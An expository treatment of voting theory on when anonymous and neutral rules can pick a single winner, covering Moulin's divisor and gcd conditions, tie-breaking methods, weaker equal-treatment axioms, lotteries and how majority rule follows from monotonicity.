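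With five voters and three outcomes, there is a little more choice of rule. The votes can split 5-0-0, 4-1-0, 3-2-0, 3-1-1 or 2-2-1. At 5-0-0 and 3-1-1, the outcome with the most votes must win. At 4-1-0 and 3-2-0, all the totals differ, so the rule may pick any of the three outcomes, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 rules in all. At 2-2-1, all nine rules elect the outcome with one vote. If *a* and *b* have two votes each and *c* has one, *c* wins. If one supporter of *a* then switches to *c*, the totals become 1, 2 and 2, and *a* must win, even though the switch took a vote from *a* and gave it to *c*.

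The example generalises to every anonymous and neutral rule with at least two voters, at least three outcomes and vote-for-one ballots. Suppose the votes are split as evenly as possible between *a* and *b*, with any odd vote going to *c*. Since *a* and *b* are tied, the winner must be some other outcome w with at most one vote. If just enough supporters of *a* then switch to w to bring it level with *b*, w can no longer win, even though it has only gained votes. So the table shows that rules exist for three, four or six outcomes, but a committee would not want to use any of them.

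### Ranking ballots

Rankings give a rule more information than votes for a single outcome. Suppose that five voters rank three outcomes and the first places split 2-2-1 among *a*, *b* and *c*. The voter who put *c* first also ranked *a* against *b*, which is enough to break the tie between them, so the rule no longer has to elect *c*.

Whether rankings help depends on the symmetries of each profile. A renaming of the outcomes is a symmetry of a profile if it produces the same collection of ballots, possibly cast by different voters. By the argument used for two voters, an anonymous and neutral rule can elect only an outcome that every symmetry of the profile leaves in place. If a profile has no such outcome, no anonymous and neutral rule can pick a single winner there. If every profile has one, we can build a rule by grouping profiles into families, where two profiles belong to the same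 family if reshuffling voters and renaming outcomes turns one into the other. The rule picks a permitted winner at one profile in each family, and renaming the outcomes then gives the winner at every other profile in that family.

The economist Hervé Moulin showed that, for ranking ballots, an anonymous and neutral single-valued rule for n voters and m outcomes exists if and only if m cannot be written as a sum of divisors of n that are each greater than 1. The sum may have a single term and may repeat a divisor. With 15 voters, the allowed divisors are 3, 5 and 15. Their sums are 3, 5, 6 and every number from 8 upwards, so such a rule exists only for 2, 4 or 7 outcomes.

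Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, proves the theorem by counting symmetries. Eight outcomes and 15 voters show how the first half works. Since 8 = 3 + 5, divide the outcomes into a group of three and a group of five, and take the renaming that moves each outcome one step round its own group. Apply this renaming repeatedly to any ranking. The group of three returns to its original order every third step and the group of five every fifth, so the whole ranking first returns after 15 steps. Give each voter one of the 15 rankings in this cycle. Renaming the outcomes once more only passes each ballot to another voter, so anonymity requires the winner to stay the same. Neutrality requires the winner to be renamed too, and the renaming moves every outcome, so no single outcome can win. In general, the number of steps before the ranking returns is the least common multiple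 of the group sizes. If every group size divides n, so does this multiple, and each ranking can be given to the same number of voters.

For the other half, suppose that a profile has g symmetries, counting the one that changes nothing. Any renaming that changes something alters every ranking ballot, so the symmetries turn one ballot into g different ones, and all g must occur equally often. The ballots therefore fall into batches whose sizes are multiples of g, so g divides n. The outcomes fall into orbits, where two outcomes share an orbit if some symmetry carries one to the other. By the orbit-stabilizer theorem, the size of each orbit divides g, and therefore n. If no outcome stays in place under every symmetry, each orbit has at least two members, so m is a sum of divisors of n greater than 1.

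In Xia's terms, each division of the outcomes into groups gives a set of coins, and no rule exists if those coins can add up to n, the number of voters. Vote-for-one ballots give one coin per group, worth the group's size, while full rankings give a single coin worth the least common multiple of the group sizes. For example, dividing five outcomes into a pair and a trio gives coins of 2 and 3 with vote-for-one ballots, which can add up to any n above 1. With rankings, the same division gives a single coin of 6. Keeping all five outcomes in one group gives a coin of 5, so with rankings no rule exists for five outcomes only when n is a multiple of 5 or 6. For two, three, four and six outcomes, a rule exists for the same values of n with either kind of ballot.

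### Adding efficiency

An anonymous and neutral rule may still elect an outcome that every voter likes less than another. An efficient rule never does this. Moulin also found when a single-winner rule can be anonymous, neutral and efficient, and *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited* (Ozkes and Sanver, 2020) gives this condition alongside the one without efficiency. With n voters and m outcomes, such a rule exists if and only if every prime factor of n is larger than m. Equivalently, gcd(m!, n) = 1, where m! is the product 1 × 2 × … × m and gcd is the greatest common divisor.

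Suppose the condition fails. Then some number d from 2 to m divides n. Divide the voters into d groups of equal size, pick d outcomes, and let the groups rank them in rotation:

| Group 1 | Group 2 | … | Group d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | a₂ | … | a_d |
| a₂ | a₃ | … | a₁ |
| … | … | … | … |
| a_d | a₁ | … | a_(d−1) |

Every voter ranks the remaining outcomes, if there are any, below these d outcomes and in the same order. Everyone prefers a₁ to all the remaining outcomes, so efficiency requires the winner to be one of the d. Now rename a₁ as a₂, a₂ as a₃, and so on, with a_d becoming a₁. This turns group 1's ballot into group 2's, group 2's into group 3's, and the last group's back into the first's, so the collection of ballots is the same as before. Anonymity therefore requires the same winner, but neutrality requires the winner to change to the outcome it was renamed as, a contradiction.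 With d = 3 and three voters, these ballots also produce a cycle of pairwise majorities, in which a₁ beats a₂, a₂ beats a₃ and a₃ beats a₁.

For the other direction, Ozkes and Sanver use a rule they call iterative plurality. It keeps only the outcomes with the most first places, removes the others from all the ballots, and repeats this with the remaining outcomes until they all have the same number of first places.

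- The rule is anonymous and neutral, because it uses nothing but counts of first places.
- It is efficient. If every voter prefers x to y, then y has no first places in the opening count and goes out at once.
- It ends with k outcomes that have t first places each, so k × t = n and k divides n. Since k is at most m, and no number from 2 to m divides n, k must be 1.

With five voters and three outcomes, the condition holds because 5 and 3! = 6 have no common factor. If the first places split 2-2-1, iterated plurality drops the outcome with one, and that voter's second choice wins by three to two. Renaming the outcomes always changes the tally of rankings, unless every outcome keeps its name. The 252 possible tallies of five rankings therefore fall into 42 families of six that differ only by renaming. An anonymous and neutral rule may elect any of the three outcomes for one tally in each family,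 and neutrality then fixes the winners for the other five. That makes 3⁴², or about 10²⁰, rules, compared with nine for vote-for-one ballots.

The two conditions can be compared for small numbers of outcomes. A rule exists when none of the listed numbers divides n.

| Outcomes | Anonymous and neutral | Anonymous, neutral and efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2, 3 |
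| 5 | 5, 6 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 6 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 7 | 6, 7, 10 | 2, 3, 5, 7 |
| 8 | 2, 15 | 2, 3, 5, 7 |

Many rules that allow ties are anonymous, neutral and efficient. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015) notes that reducing each tied set to a single winner while keeping all three properties is possible only under the gcd condition, which fails in most cases. The paper therefore turns to weaker versions of anonymity and neutrality.

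### When the result is a full ranking

Some groups need a strict ranking of all the outcomes, for example to fill posts as they fall vacant. Vote-for-one ballots cannot supply one. If everybody names *a*, the ballots do not distinguish *b* from *c*, so neutrality forbids placing either above the other, as a strict ranking must. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Anonymous and neutral majority rules*, therefore let voters submit strict rankings, and prove that an anonymous and neutral rule that produces a strict ranking exists if and only if gcd(m!, n) = 1. The same condition applies to efficient single winners, although this result does not assume efficiency.

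A renaming that moves some outcomes can leave a single winner in place, but it always changes a strict ranking. One profile with a symmetry other than the identity is therefore enough to rule out every anonymous and neutral rule that returns a strict ranking. If some d from 2 to m divides n, the rotating ballots provide such a profile. Otherwise no such profile exists, because the number of symmetries of a profile divides both n, as in the proof of Moulin's theorem, and m!, the number of all renamings, so it must be 1. A rule can then be defined by choosing any ranking at one profile in each family, since anonymity and neutrality determine the rest. Five voters and three outcomes give 42 families and 6 possible rankings for each, so there are 6⁴² rules.

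Most of these are absurd, so Bubboloni and Gori also require the rule to respect large majorities. Whenever at least ν voters place one outcome above another, the group's ranking must do the same. A rule that meets this requirement alone exists if and only if ν is greater than n(m − 1)/m, because smaller majorities can contradict one another. Bubboloni and Gori prove that when this condition and the one for anonymity and neutrality both hold, some rule meets all three requirements. For example, when five voters rank three outcomes, a rule can always follow any four who agree on a pair, but no rule can do this for every three.

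Theorem 1 of Xia also covers ballots and results between the two extremes, such as short lists and committees. Suppose that two voters fill two seats from four candidates, and each voter names an unordered pair. If one names *a* and *b* and the other names *c* and *d*, no anonymous and neutral rule can fill the seats. The committee of *a* and *b* is no better supported than that of *c* and *d*, and a mixed pair such as *a* and *c* is no better supported than *b* and *c*. If the voters also say which of their two names they prefer, their first choices can form the committee. For four candidates and two seats, an anonymous and neutral rule exists with unordered ballots unless the number of voters is divisible by 2 or 3, and with ordered ballots unless it is divisible by 3 or 4.

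### A condition that often goes with the wrong theorem

The condition gcd(m!, n) = 1 is correct for efficient winners and for full rankings, but not for a single winner that need not be efficient. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, gives it as Moulin's condition for an anonymous and neutral rule with a single winner, without mentioning efficiency. With two voters and three outcomes, gcd(3!, 2) = 2, so this version implies that no such rule exists. But the rule that elects the voters' shared favourite if they have one, and otherwise the outcome that neither ranks first, is anonymous and neutral.

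That rule is not efficient. If the ballots are *a*, *b*, *c* and *b*, *a*, *c*, it elects *c*, which both voters rank last. Every other anonymous and neutral rule must also elect *c* here, because swapping *a* and *b* just exchanges the two ballots. In their paper on breaking ties, Bubboloni and Gori rightly attach the gcd condition to efficient rules. With 15 voters, the plain condition allows 2, 4 or 7 outcomes, while the gcd condition allows only 2.

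### How rare the rules are, and how perverse

The gap between the two conditions leaves extra cases in which equal treatment is possible, but Campbell and Kelly (2015) show in *The finer structure of resolute, neutral, and anonymous social choice correspondences* that these cases are few and that the rules in them have undesirable properties.

If two or more different primes divide the number of voters, anonymous and neutral rules exist for only finitely many values of m, the number of outcomes. For any two such primes p and q, every whole number above pq − p − q is a sum of p's and q's, and by Moulin's theorem no rule exists for these numbers of outcomes. For 15 voters the bound is 15 − 3 − 5 = 7, which is the largest number of outcomes for which a rule exists. For six voters it is 6 − 2 − 3 = 1, so six voters, or any multiple of six, cannot have an anonymous and neutral rule for two or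 more outcomes. Ten voters can have one only for three outcomes. When the number of voters is a power of a single prime, rules exist for infinitely many values of m. Nine voters, for instance, can have a rule whenever 3 does not divide m.

The second result concerns p, the smallest prime that divides n. According to Ozkes and Sanver, if m is greater than p, every anonymous and neutral rule sometimes elects an outcome in the bottom half of every voter's ranking.

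If an anonymous and neutral rule always picks a single winner from m outcomes, and p divides the number of voters n, with 1 < p ≤ m, then on some profile the winner is below the middle of every ballot. No such rule exists when p divides m, so dividing m by p leaves a remainder r between 1 and p − 1. The profile is built by sorting all but r of the outcomes into groups of p. Every voter ranks the grouped outcomes above the r left over, which appear in the same order on every ballot. Rotating every group one step at a time gives p different rankings, and n/p voters cast each one. Another rotation only changes which voters cast which ballots, so by anonymity and neutrality it must leave the winner in place. Since it moves every grouped outcome, the winner is one of the r left over. These are all below the middle of every ballot, because at least p outcomes are ranked above them and there are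 fewer than p of them.

If dividing the number of outcomes by a divisor of the number of voters leaves a remainder of 1, any anonymous and neutral rule that exists must, for some profile, elect the outcome that every voter ranks last. With two voters and 101 outcomes, for example, the rule must sometimes elect the outcome both rank 101st. The same happens with 15 voters and either four or seven outcomes, so 15 voters have an acceptable rule only when there are two outcomes. It also happens whenever the number of voters is even and the number of outcomes is odd, if a rule exists at all.

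Together with Moulin's second theorem, this settles which rules are available to two or more voters who submit rankings. If m is smaller than p, an efficient rule exists, such as iterated plurality. If m is a multiple of p, no rule exists. For all other values of m, either no rule exists or every rule can elect an outcome from the bottom half of every ballot. A group with an even number of members always falls into one of the last two cases, because p is then 2. The extra cases allowed by dropping efficiency are therefore of no practical use, and equal treatment is compatible with sensible choice only when the stricter gcd condition holds. That condition holds for about half of all large electorate sizes when there are two outcomes, a third when there are three or four, and 23 per cent when there are seven to ten.

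### The New York primary

Xia applies the theory to the 2021 Democratic primary for mayor of New York City. Thirteen candidates qualified, each voter could rank up to five, and close to a million people voted. The number of voters is far above m²/2, which is 84.5 for 13 candidates, so by Theorem 2 no anonymous and neutral rule can guarantee a single winner.

Because voters may rank just one candidate, it is easy to construct a profile from which no anonymous and neutral rule can choose a single winner. If the number of voters is even, half can list only *a* and the other half only *b*. Then *a* and *b* are tied, as are the eleven candidates with no votes. If the number is odd, three candidates can get one vote each, two others can split the rest equally, and eight can get none. In both cases every candidate has a rival from whom the ballots do not distinguish them, so the argument applies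 to any method of counting.

If voters ranked all 13 candidates, whether an efficient rule exists would depend on turnout. One would exist if no prime up to 13 divided the number of ballots, which is true of about 19 per cent of large numbers. But nobody knows the exact turnout when the rules are written, and a single extra ballot can make such a rule impossible.

The conflict is therefore possible in almost any large election, but it arises only at profiles with the right symmetry, which are improbable when there are many voters. For complete rankings and a fixed number of outcomes, Xia proves in the 2020 paper that the probability of a profile where no anonymous and neutral rule can pick a single winner falls towards zero as the number of voters grows. The proof assumes that each voter's ranking varies independently and that no ranking is too unlikely, but it allows any correlation between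 voters' underlying preferences. Such profiles can be common in a small committee. If two people each choose between two outcomes by tossing a coin, they disagree, and so produce such a profile, half the time.

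## Ties, tie-breaking and weaker forms of equal treatment

When no anonymous and neutral rule always selects a single winner, a group must relax one of these demands. It can accept ties, break them as evenly as the ballots allow, settle for a weaker form of neutrality or anonymity, or draw lots. Voters submit rankings throughout, and *abc* means that *a* is ranked first, *b* second and *c* third. With two outcomes, a ranking amounts to a vote for one of them.

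### Accepting ties

Common rules produce more ties than anonymity and neutrality require. The Borda rule gives an outcome one point for every outcome ranked below it on a ballot, and elects the outcome with the most points. Suppose two of five voters submit *abc* and the other three submit *bca*, *cab* and *cba*. Each outcome then gets five points. Because 5 and 3! have no common factor greater than 1, no renaming of the outcomes leaves this collection of ballots unchanged, so an anonymous and neutral rule could elect any one of the three alone. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* shows that the Borda rule and three well-known rules based on head-to-head comparisons guarantee a single winner only when there are two outcomes and an odd number of voters.

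Ozkes and Sanver show that if a set-valued rule is anonymous, neutral and efficient, then for every divisor d of n no larger than m, it returns exactly d tied outcomes at some profile. The proof uses the rotating ballots from the previous section, where efficiency excludes all but d outcomes and the rotation forces those d to tie. Iterated plurality produces only ties of these sizes, so with six voters and five outcomes, the only unavoidable ties are between two or three outcomes. For any anonymous, neutral and efficient rule, applying iterated plurality to its tied outcomes eliminates ties of all other sizes.

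The sizes alone do not determine which ties a rule should keep. In an example from Ozkes and Sanver, two voters submit *abc* and *cba*, and the Borda rule ties all three outcomes with two points each. Since 3 does not divide 2, this tie is avoidable, and iterated plurality reduces it to *a* and *c*. However, an anonymous and neutral rule can elect *b* alone, because swapping *a* and *c* exchanges the two ballots and leaves *b* in place. Electing *b* is also a sensible compromise, since neither voter ranks it last.

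### Breaking ties as fairly as possible

Most groups break ties with a fixed order of the outcomes, which violates neutrality, or let a particular voter decide, which violates anonymity. Both violations occur even where the ballots contain enough information for a fair choice.

Xia therefore judges tie-breaking one profile at a time. A refinement of a set-valued rule picks one of the tied outcomes at each profile. A profile is problematic for an anonymous and neutral rule if every refinement violates anonymity or neutrality there, which happens exactly when each tied outcome is changed by at least one of the profile's symmetries. A most equitable refinement satisfies both axioms at every other profile. Such a refinement always exists, whether the ballots and results are rankings, shorter lists or committees, because anonymity and neutrality only link profiles that differ by renaming voters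 or alternatives. The choice for one such family of profiles therefore doesn't restrict the choice for another. No other refinement satisfies both axioms at a profile where a most equitable one fails, so the group can adopt it without knowing which profiles are likely.

Two voters and three outcomes make a small test case. Up to renaming, voter 1 submits *abc*, which leaves six possibilities for voter 2.

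| Voter 2's ballot | Swap that leaves the profile's tally unchanged | Plurality winners | Borda winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* | none | *a* | *a* |
| *acb* | *b* and *c* | *a* | *a* |
| *bac* | *a* and *b* | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* |
| *bca* | none | *a*, *b* | *b* |
| *cab* | none | *a*, *c* | *a* |
| *cba* | *a* and *c* | *a*, *c* | *a*, *b*, *c* |

Plurality ties in four rows, but only the rows for *bac* and *cba* are problematic. Under the Borda rule, only the row for *bac* is problematic, because the tie at *cba* includes *b*, which every most equitable refinement must elect there.

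Breaking plurality's two other ties by the fixed order *a*, *b*, *c* is unfair. It elects *a* whether voter 2 submits *bca* or *cab*. Reordering the voters and renaming the outcomes turns the first profile into the second, and turns *a* into *c*. An anonymous and neutral rule that elects *a* in the first profile must therefore elect *c* in the second.

Xia's method for finding a most equitable refinement, most-favorable-permutation tie-breaking, also begins with a fixed order, but uses it differently:

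1. Choose a priority order of the outcomes, say *a*, *b*, *c*, and list all rankings alphabetically in that order.
2. Find the renaming of the outcomes that gives as many ballots as possible to *abc*, then as many as possible to *acb*, and so on down the list.
3. Among the tied outcomes that every symmetry leaves in place, elect the one whose new name has the highest priority.

The order favours no outcome, because the method turns all the profiles in a family into the same tally before applying the order. In the five-voter example, *abc* is the only ranking with two ballots, so the outcomes keep their names and *a* wins. In general, if one ranking has more ballots than any other, the method elects the tied outcome that this ranking places highest.

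If every tied outcome is changed by some symmetry, the method needs a backup tie-breaker. At every profile, a fixed order of the alternatives preserves anonymity, while following a fixed voter's preferences preserves neutrality.

The method is equitable only with respect to the two axioms. When the ballots are *abc* and *bca*, it breaks the plurality tie in favour of *a*, even though voter 2 ranks *a* last and neither voter ranks *b* below second. Another most equitable refinement would elect *b*.

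The method is also fast for complete rankings. The most common ranking must become *abc* (or its equivalent for more outcomes), so the method tries at most one renaming per ballot. For shorter lists, Xia's general procedure tries all m! renamings, or about 6.2 billion for the 13 candidates in the New York primary.

### What the ballots settle and what they leave open

Feys separates these two parts for tie-breaking in general, including in chess tournaments, sports leagues and elections. Two contestants belong to the same group when some symmetry of the record carries one to the other, so the groups are the orbits from the proof of Moulin's theorem. For example, when three voters submit *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, all three outcomes form one group. Feys proves that every strict tie-breaking rule of a certain kind consists of this grouping, which the record determines, and a completion that orders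 the groups and the members within each group.

Feys calls the whole completion arbitrary, but a neutral rule can order the groups, while ordering the members of a group always violates neutrality. With the ballots *abc* and *cba*, the groups are {*a*, *c*} and {*b*}, and a neutral rule can place *b* first. The theorem covers only rules that keep each group together in the final ranking. For these ballots, that excludes the rankings *abc* and *cba*, since both put *b* between *a* and *c*.

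The grouping explains why even a long list of tie-breaking criteria cannot break every tie. Chess tournaments and football leagues can use opponents' scores, goal difference or head-to-head results, but all such criteria give equal values to contestants whose records are symmetric. Organisers must then share the prize, favour someone by identity, draw lots or use outside information, such as pre-tournament seedings.

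### Letting every outcome win equally often

Ozkes and Sanver propose a weaker form of neutrality for single-valued rules, called consequential neutrality, which requires every outcome to win at the same number of profiles. Every neutral rule has this property, but so do some rules that are not neutral. With two voters and two outcomes, six of the sixteen rules make each outcome win at two of the four profiles. Four of these are neutral. The other two return one outcome when the voters agree and the other when they disagree, so they are anonymous but not neutral.

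For two voters and three outcomes, there are about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ consequentially neutral rules and only 729 neutral ones. (The formula in the paper gives m! times too many, which for two voters and two outcomes would mean twelve rules instead of six.)

Efficient rules of this kind exist in many cases where Moulin's theorem excludes neutral ones. Six voters with five outcomes, for instance, can start from iterated plurality, which leaves ties of two or three. There are ten possible sets of three tied outcomes, and by neutrality each occurs at the same number of profiles. Numbering the outcomes 1 to 5, the group can divide these sets evenly:

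| Winner | Ties of three that it wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} |
| 2 | {2, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 5} |
| 3 | {3, 4, 5}, {1, 3, 4} |
| 4 | {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 5} |
| 5 | {1, 2, 5}, {1, 3, 5} |

The ten possible pairs divide in the same way. The resulting rule is anonymous, efficient and consequentially neutral. The construction works whenever m does not divide n and, for every divisor k of n from 2 to m, the number of k-member sets of outcomes is a multiple of m. Both conditions hold if m is a prime that does not divide n, so with six voters such a rule exists for infinitely many values of m.

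Such a rule also exists for two voters and at least four outcomes. If the voters share a favourite, it wins. If their favourites differ, the rule looks at the first two outcomes, in a fixed order, that are nobody's favourite. It elects one favourite if the voters rank these two outcomes the same way, and the other if they don't. For any two different favourites, the voters agree on this ranking in exactly half of the profiles, so each favourite wins equally often.

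With two voters and two outcomes, an anonymous and efficient rule that always picks a single winner cannot let each outcome win at the same number of profiles. Efficiency gives each outcome one of the two unanimous profiles, and anonymity requires the same winner at both divided profiles, so one outcome wins at three profiles and the other at one.

Ozkes and Sanver also prove that, if efficiency is not required, an anonymous and consequentially neutral rule exists whenever there are more outcomes than voters. They leave the other cases open, but a rule like x + y mod 3 shows that one exists in those cases too. Number the outcomes from 0 to m − 1, add up the numbers of the voters' favourites, and elect the outcome whose number is the remainder after division by m. However the others vote, each of the last voter's m possible favourites gives a different winner. Each outcome is the favourite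 on equally many rankings, so all outcomes win equally often.

Such a rule can reject a unanimous favourite, so consequential neutrality guarantees little by itself. Even if the rule is also efficient, outcomes that win at the same number of profiles have equal chances only if all profiles are equally likely. Outcome 1 also still wins every tie among 1, 2 and 3.

### Weaker forms of anonymity

*Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* groups the voters into subcommittees and the outcomes into classes, and requires a rule to treat voters equally only within each subcommittee and outcomes equally only within each class. An efficient single-valued rule of this kind exists if and only if no number from 2 up to the size of the largest class divides the size of every subcommittee. When this condition holds, every set-valued rule that meets the same equal-treatment requirements has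 a single-valued refinement that also meets them.

A committee with a president always meets the condition, because the president is a subcommittee of one. The president need not be a dictator and may have only the power to break ties. Without a president, ten voters in subcommittees of three and seven also meet it, but subcommittees of four and six do not, since 2 divides both. Dividing the outcomes into groups can also help. With nine voters and four candidates, an efficient single-valued rule cannot treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, because 3 divides 9. Such a rule does exist if two of the candidates are women, two are men, and it has to treat candidates alike only within each sex.

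Voters can have equal positions without being interchangeable. According to Xia, *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi et al., 2021) proposes a notion of equity for two outcomes that is weaker than anonymity and justifies representative democracy. Suppose nine voters live in three districts of three, each district decides by majority, and the majority of districts prevails. This rule is not anonymous, since four voters win if they form majorities in two districts but lose if three of them live in one. Yet no voter has a better position than another, because for any two voters, some rearrangement of all nine puts the first in the second's place without changing the result, however they vote.

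Under this kind of equality, a small minority can be a winning coalition, meaning a set of voters who win whenever they all vote alike. Suppose a company has five departments and five grades of seniority, with one voter for each combination. An outcome wins if an entire department and an entire grade vote for it, and otherwise the majority decides. Two outcomes cannot both win in this way, because every department shares a member with every grade. Nine voters can defeat the other 16, and with 101 departments and 101 grades, 201 voters can defeat the other 10,000.

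No winning coalition can have fewer than √n members. Any two winning coalitions must share a voter, since otherwise they could vote for different outcomes and both would win. If a winning coalition has s members and the voters are rearranged by a random reshuffle from among those that never change a result, each member is equally likely to land in any of the n places. On average, then, s²/n members land in places that belonged to the original coalition. The reshuffled coalition also wins, so this overlap is always at least one, and s² is at least n. The lower bound is five for 25 voters and 101 for 10,201.

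This weaker condition is sometimes compatible with neutrality and a single winner even when the number of voters is even. Suppose six voters occupy the edges of a tetrahedron, whose rotations can carry any edge to any other. If they split 3–3, either one side's edges share a corner and the other's form a triangle, or each side's edges form a path through all four corners. In the first case, the rule can choose the side whose edges share a corner. In the second, one path always twists to the left and the other to the right, and rotations preserve the direction of twist, so the rule can choose the side whose path twists to the right.

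With two or four voters, no such arrangement works, because any set of reshuffles that puts all voters on the same footing includes one that swaps them in pairs or moves all four in a cycle. Under that reshuffle, the two camps in some divided vote trade places.

### Drawing lots

A group can also keep full anonymity and neutrality by applying them to the probabilities of outcomes. It can use a fair lottery only to break ties, or it can use the uniform random dictatorship, which always draws one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite. This rule is anonymous and neutral, and it is also efficient because an outcome that everyone likes less than another is nobody's favourite.

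Hermida-Rivera (2025), in *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules*, proves that the uniform random dictatorship is the only self-equivalent rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, efficiency and monotonicity. Voters can rank voting rules by the outcomes they would produce, and a rule is, roughly, self-equivalent if a society that uses it to decide whether to replace it will keep it. Monotonicity here means that an outcome's probability never falls when no voter ranks it lower than before.

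Plurality is not self-equivalent. Suppose four voters submit *abc*, *bca*, *cab* and *bca*. Plurality elects *b*, but the first and third voters prefer *a* to *b*, so they would rank a rival rule that elects *a* above plurality. With two of the four first places, the rival could replace plurality. The random dictatorship is self-equivalent because it is a lottery over the individual dictatorships. Each voter can rank their own dictatorship first, since it elects their favourite, so drawing a voter to choose among the rules gives the same lottery.

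This stability has serious drawbacks. If 99 of 100 voters rank *a* first, another outcome wins one time in a hundred. If two voters submit the rankings *abc* and *cba*, the compromise *b* can never win. Using a lottery only to break ties avoids the first problem, but by Hermida-Rivera's theorem, an efficient and monotonic rule that does this is not self-equivalent.

### How fast the problem fades in large electorates

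In the 2020 paper, Xia also calculates how fast problematic profiles become rare as the electorate grows. The rate depends on which probability distributions over rankings the voters may have. The probability of a clash falls exponentially with n if no mixture of the permitted distributions has symmetries that between them move every outcome, and as a power of n otherwise. The table gives these powers, without constant factors, for the case where some mixture makes all rankings equally likely.

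| Outcomes | Scoring rule, ties broken by a fixed order or voter | Ties broken by the most popular singleton ranking | Best possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−3/2) | n^(−2) |
| 4 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−6) | n^(−6) |
| 5 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−30) | n^(−48) |

Scoring rules, such as plurality and the Borda rule, award points to alternatives by their position on each ballot. The most popular singleton ranking is the most common ranking after excluding any that appear on the same number of ballots as another ranking. When such a ranking exists, using it to break ties is anonymous and neutral.

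The powers of n depend on how many equations the tally must satisfy, because each equation makes a profile less likely by a factor of about √n. A fixed order can violate neutrality as soon as two outcomes tie, which takes one equation. With three outcomes, a profile that is symmetric under rotation must have equal numbers of *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, and equal numbers of *acb*, *bac* and *cba*. These four equations give n^(−2). If the number of voters grows from 100 to 10,000, the probability of a clash falls by a factor of about 10 with a fixed order, 1,000 with the singleton ranking and 10,000 with the best possible rule.

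With three outcomes, the rule that satisfies anonymity and neutrality most often isn't necessarily one that a group would want. If the ballots are symmetric under swapping *a* and *b*, the rule must elect *c* to respect both axioms, even if *c* is everyone's last choice. A refinement of plurality must instead elect *a* or *b* whenever *c* has fewer first-place votes than they do. The symmetry requires only three equalities among the ballot counts, so when the number of voters *n* is even, the probability that such a refinement violates one of the axioms cannot shrink faster than n^(−3/2).

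### Single winners at ordinary profiles

Since symmetric profiles are rare, a group might accept ties in them and require a single winner in all others. Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, show that even a weaker requirement conflicts with a mild condition on how the result changes when a new candidate enters.

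The margin of one candidate over another is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. Holliday and colleagues call a profile uniquely weighted if no two pairs of candidates have the same margin, and a rule quasi-resolute if it returns a single winner at every such profile. A uniquely weighted profile has no symmetries, because a symmetry would map some pair of candidates to another pair with the same margin. In a large electorate, almost every profile should be uniquely weighted.

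The other condition is binary expansion consistency. If *x* is among the winners, and *x* alone would win a head-to-head contest against a newcomer, then *x* must still be among the winners after the newcomer enters. This prevents spoilers. Holliday and colleagues mention the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where polling suggests that Al Gore would have beaten George W. Bush one-on-one, but Gore lost under plurality with Ralph Nader also running.

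For elections with up to four candidates, no rule is anonymous, neutral, quasi-resolute and consistent in this sense. With at most three candidates, the conditions are compatible. The proof uses a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a list of logical conditions can all hold together, and the proof checker Lean verified the translation of the problem into such conditions. With four or more candidates, familiar rules satisfy either quasi-resoluteness or consistency. Ranked pairs, which builds a ranking by accepting majority victories from the largest margin down, is quasi-resolute but allows spoilers. Split Cycle, which discards the weakest majority victory in each cycle, prevents spoilers but leaves ties at some uniquely weighted profiles.

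Giving up neutrality removes the conflict. For example, a rule can fix an order of the candidates and elect the first one whom no later candidate beats by a majority. This rule is anonymous, always returns a single winner and satisfies binary expansion consistency, but the fixed order gives some candidates an advantage.

A second theorem replaces quasi-resoluteness with two other conditions. A two-candidate election must have a single winner unless the vote is tied, and the number of winners must not grow when a newcomer enters who would lose head-to-head to one of the current winners. These conditions are compatible with anonymity, neutrality and binary expansion consistency for up to five candidates but not for six. Neither theorem measures how often a rule must fail, so Xia's rates do not carry over to these conflicts. However, a spoiler can occur without the exact coincidence in vote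 totals that a violation at a symmetric profile requires.

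## Majority and plurality rule from the axioms

Anonymity and neutrality exclude most rules but admit some that no group would use. Majority and plurality rule follow when a further condition ensures that a vote for an outcome helps that outcome.

### Three voters and two outcomes

Three voters who choose between *a* and *b* can produce 2³ = 8 profiles, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. An anonymous rule depends only on the number of votes for *a*, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so 2⁴ = 16 rules are anonymous. Under a neutral rule, swapping *a* and *b* in every vote swaps the result, so the result at (*a*, *a*, *b*) determines the result at (*b*, *b*, *a*). The eight profiles form four such pairs, so 16 rules are neutral. A rule with both properties is determined by whether the majority wins 3–0 votes and whether it wins 2–1 votes, so four rules have both.

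| Votes for *a* | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | *a* | *a* | *b* | *b* |
| Minority | *b* | *b* | *a* | *a* |
| Parity | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| Reverse parity | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* |

Idempotence excludes minority and reverse parity, which both return the other outcome when the vote is unanimous, but it allows parity. Parity returns *a* if an odd number of voters name it and *b* otherwise, so with three voters it returns the unanimous choice if there is one and the dissenter's choice if not. Under parity any voter can change the result at any profile, while under majority rule a voter can do this only when the other two disagree. Parity is anonymous, neutral and idempotent for every odd number of voters, but voting for an outcome can make it lose. At (*a*, *b*, *b*) the winner is *a*, but if voter 2 switches to *a*, the winner is *b*.

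A monotonic rule never does this, and majority is the only monotonic rule among the four. Monotonicity also makes idempotence unnecessary as a separate axiom. If a neutral, monotonic rule rejected a unanimous vote for *a*, *b* would win with no votes. By monotonicity, *b* would then win at every profile, which contradicts neutrality.

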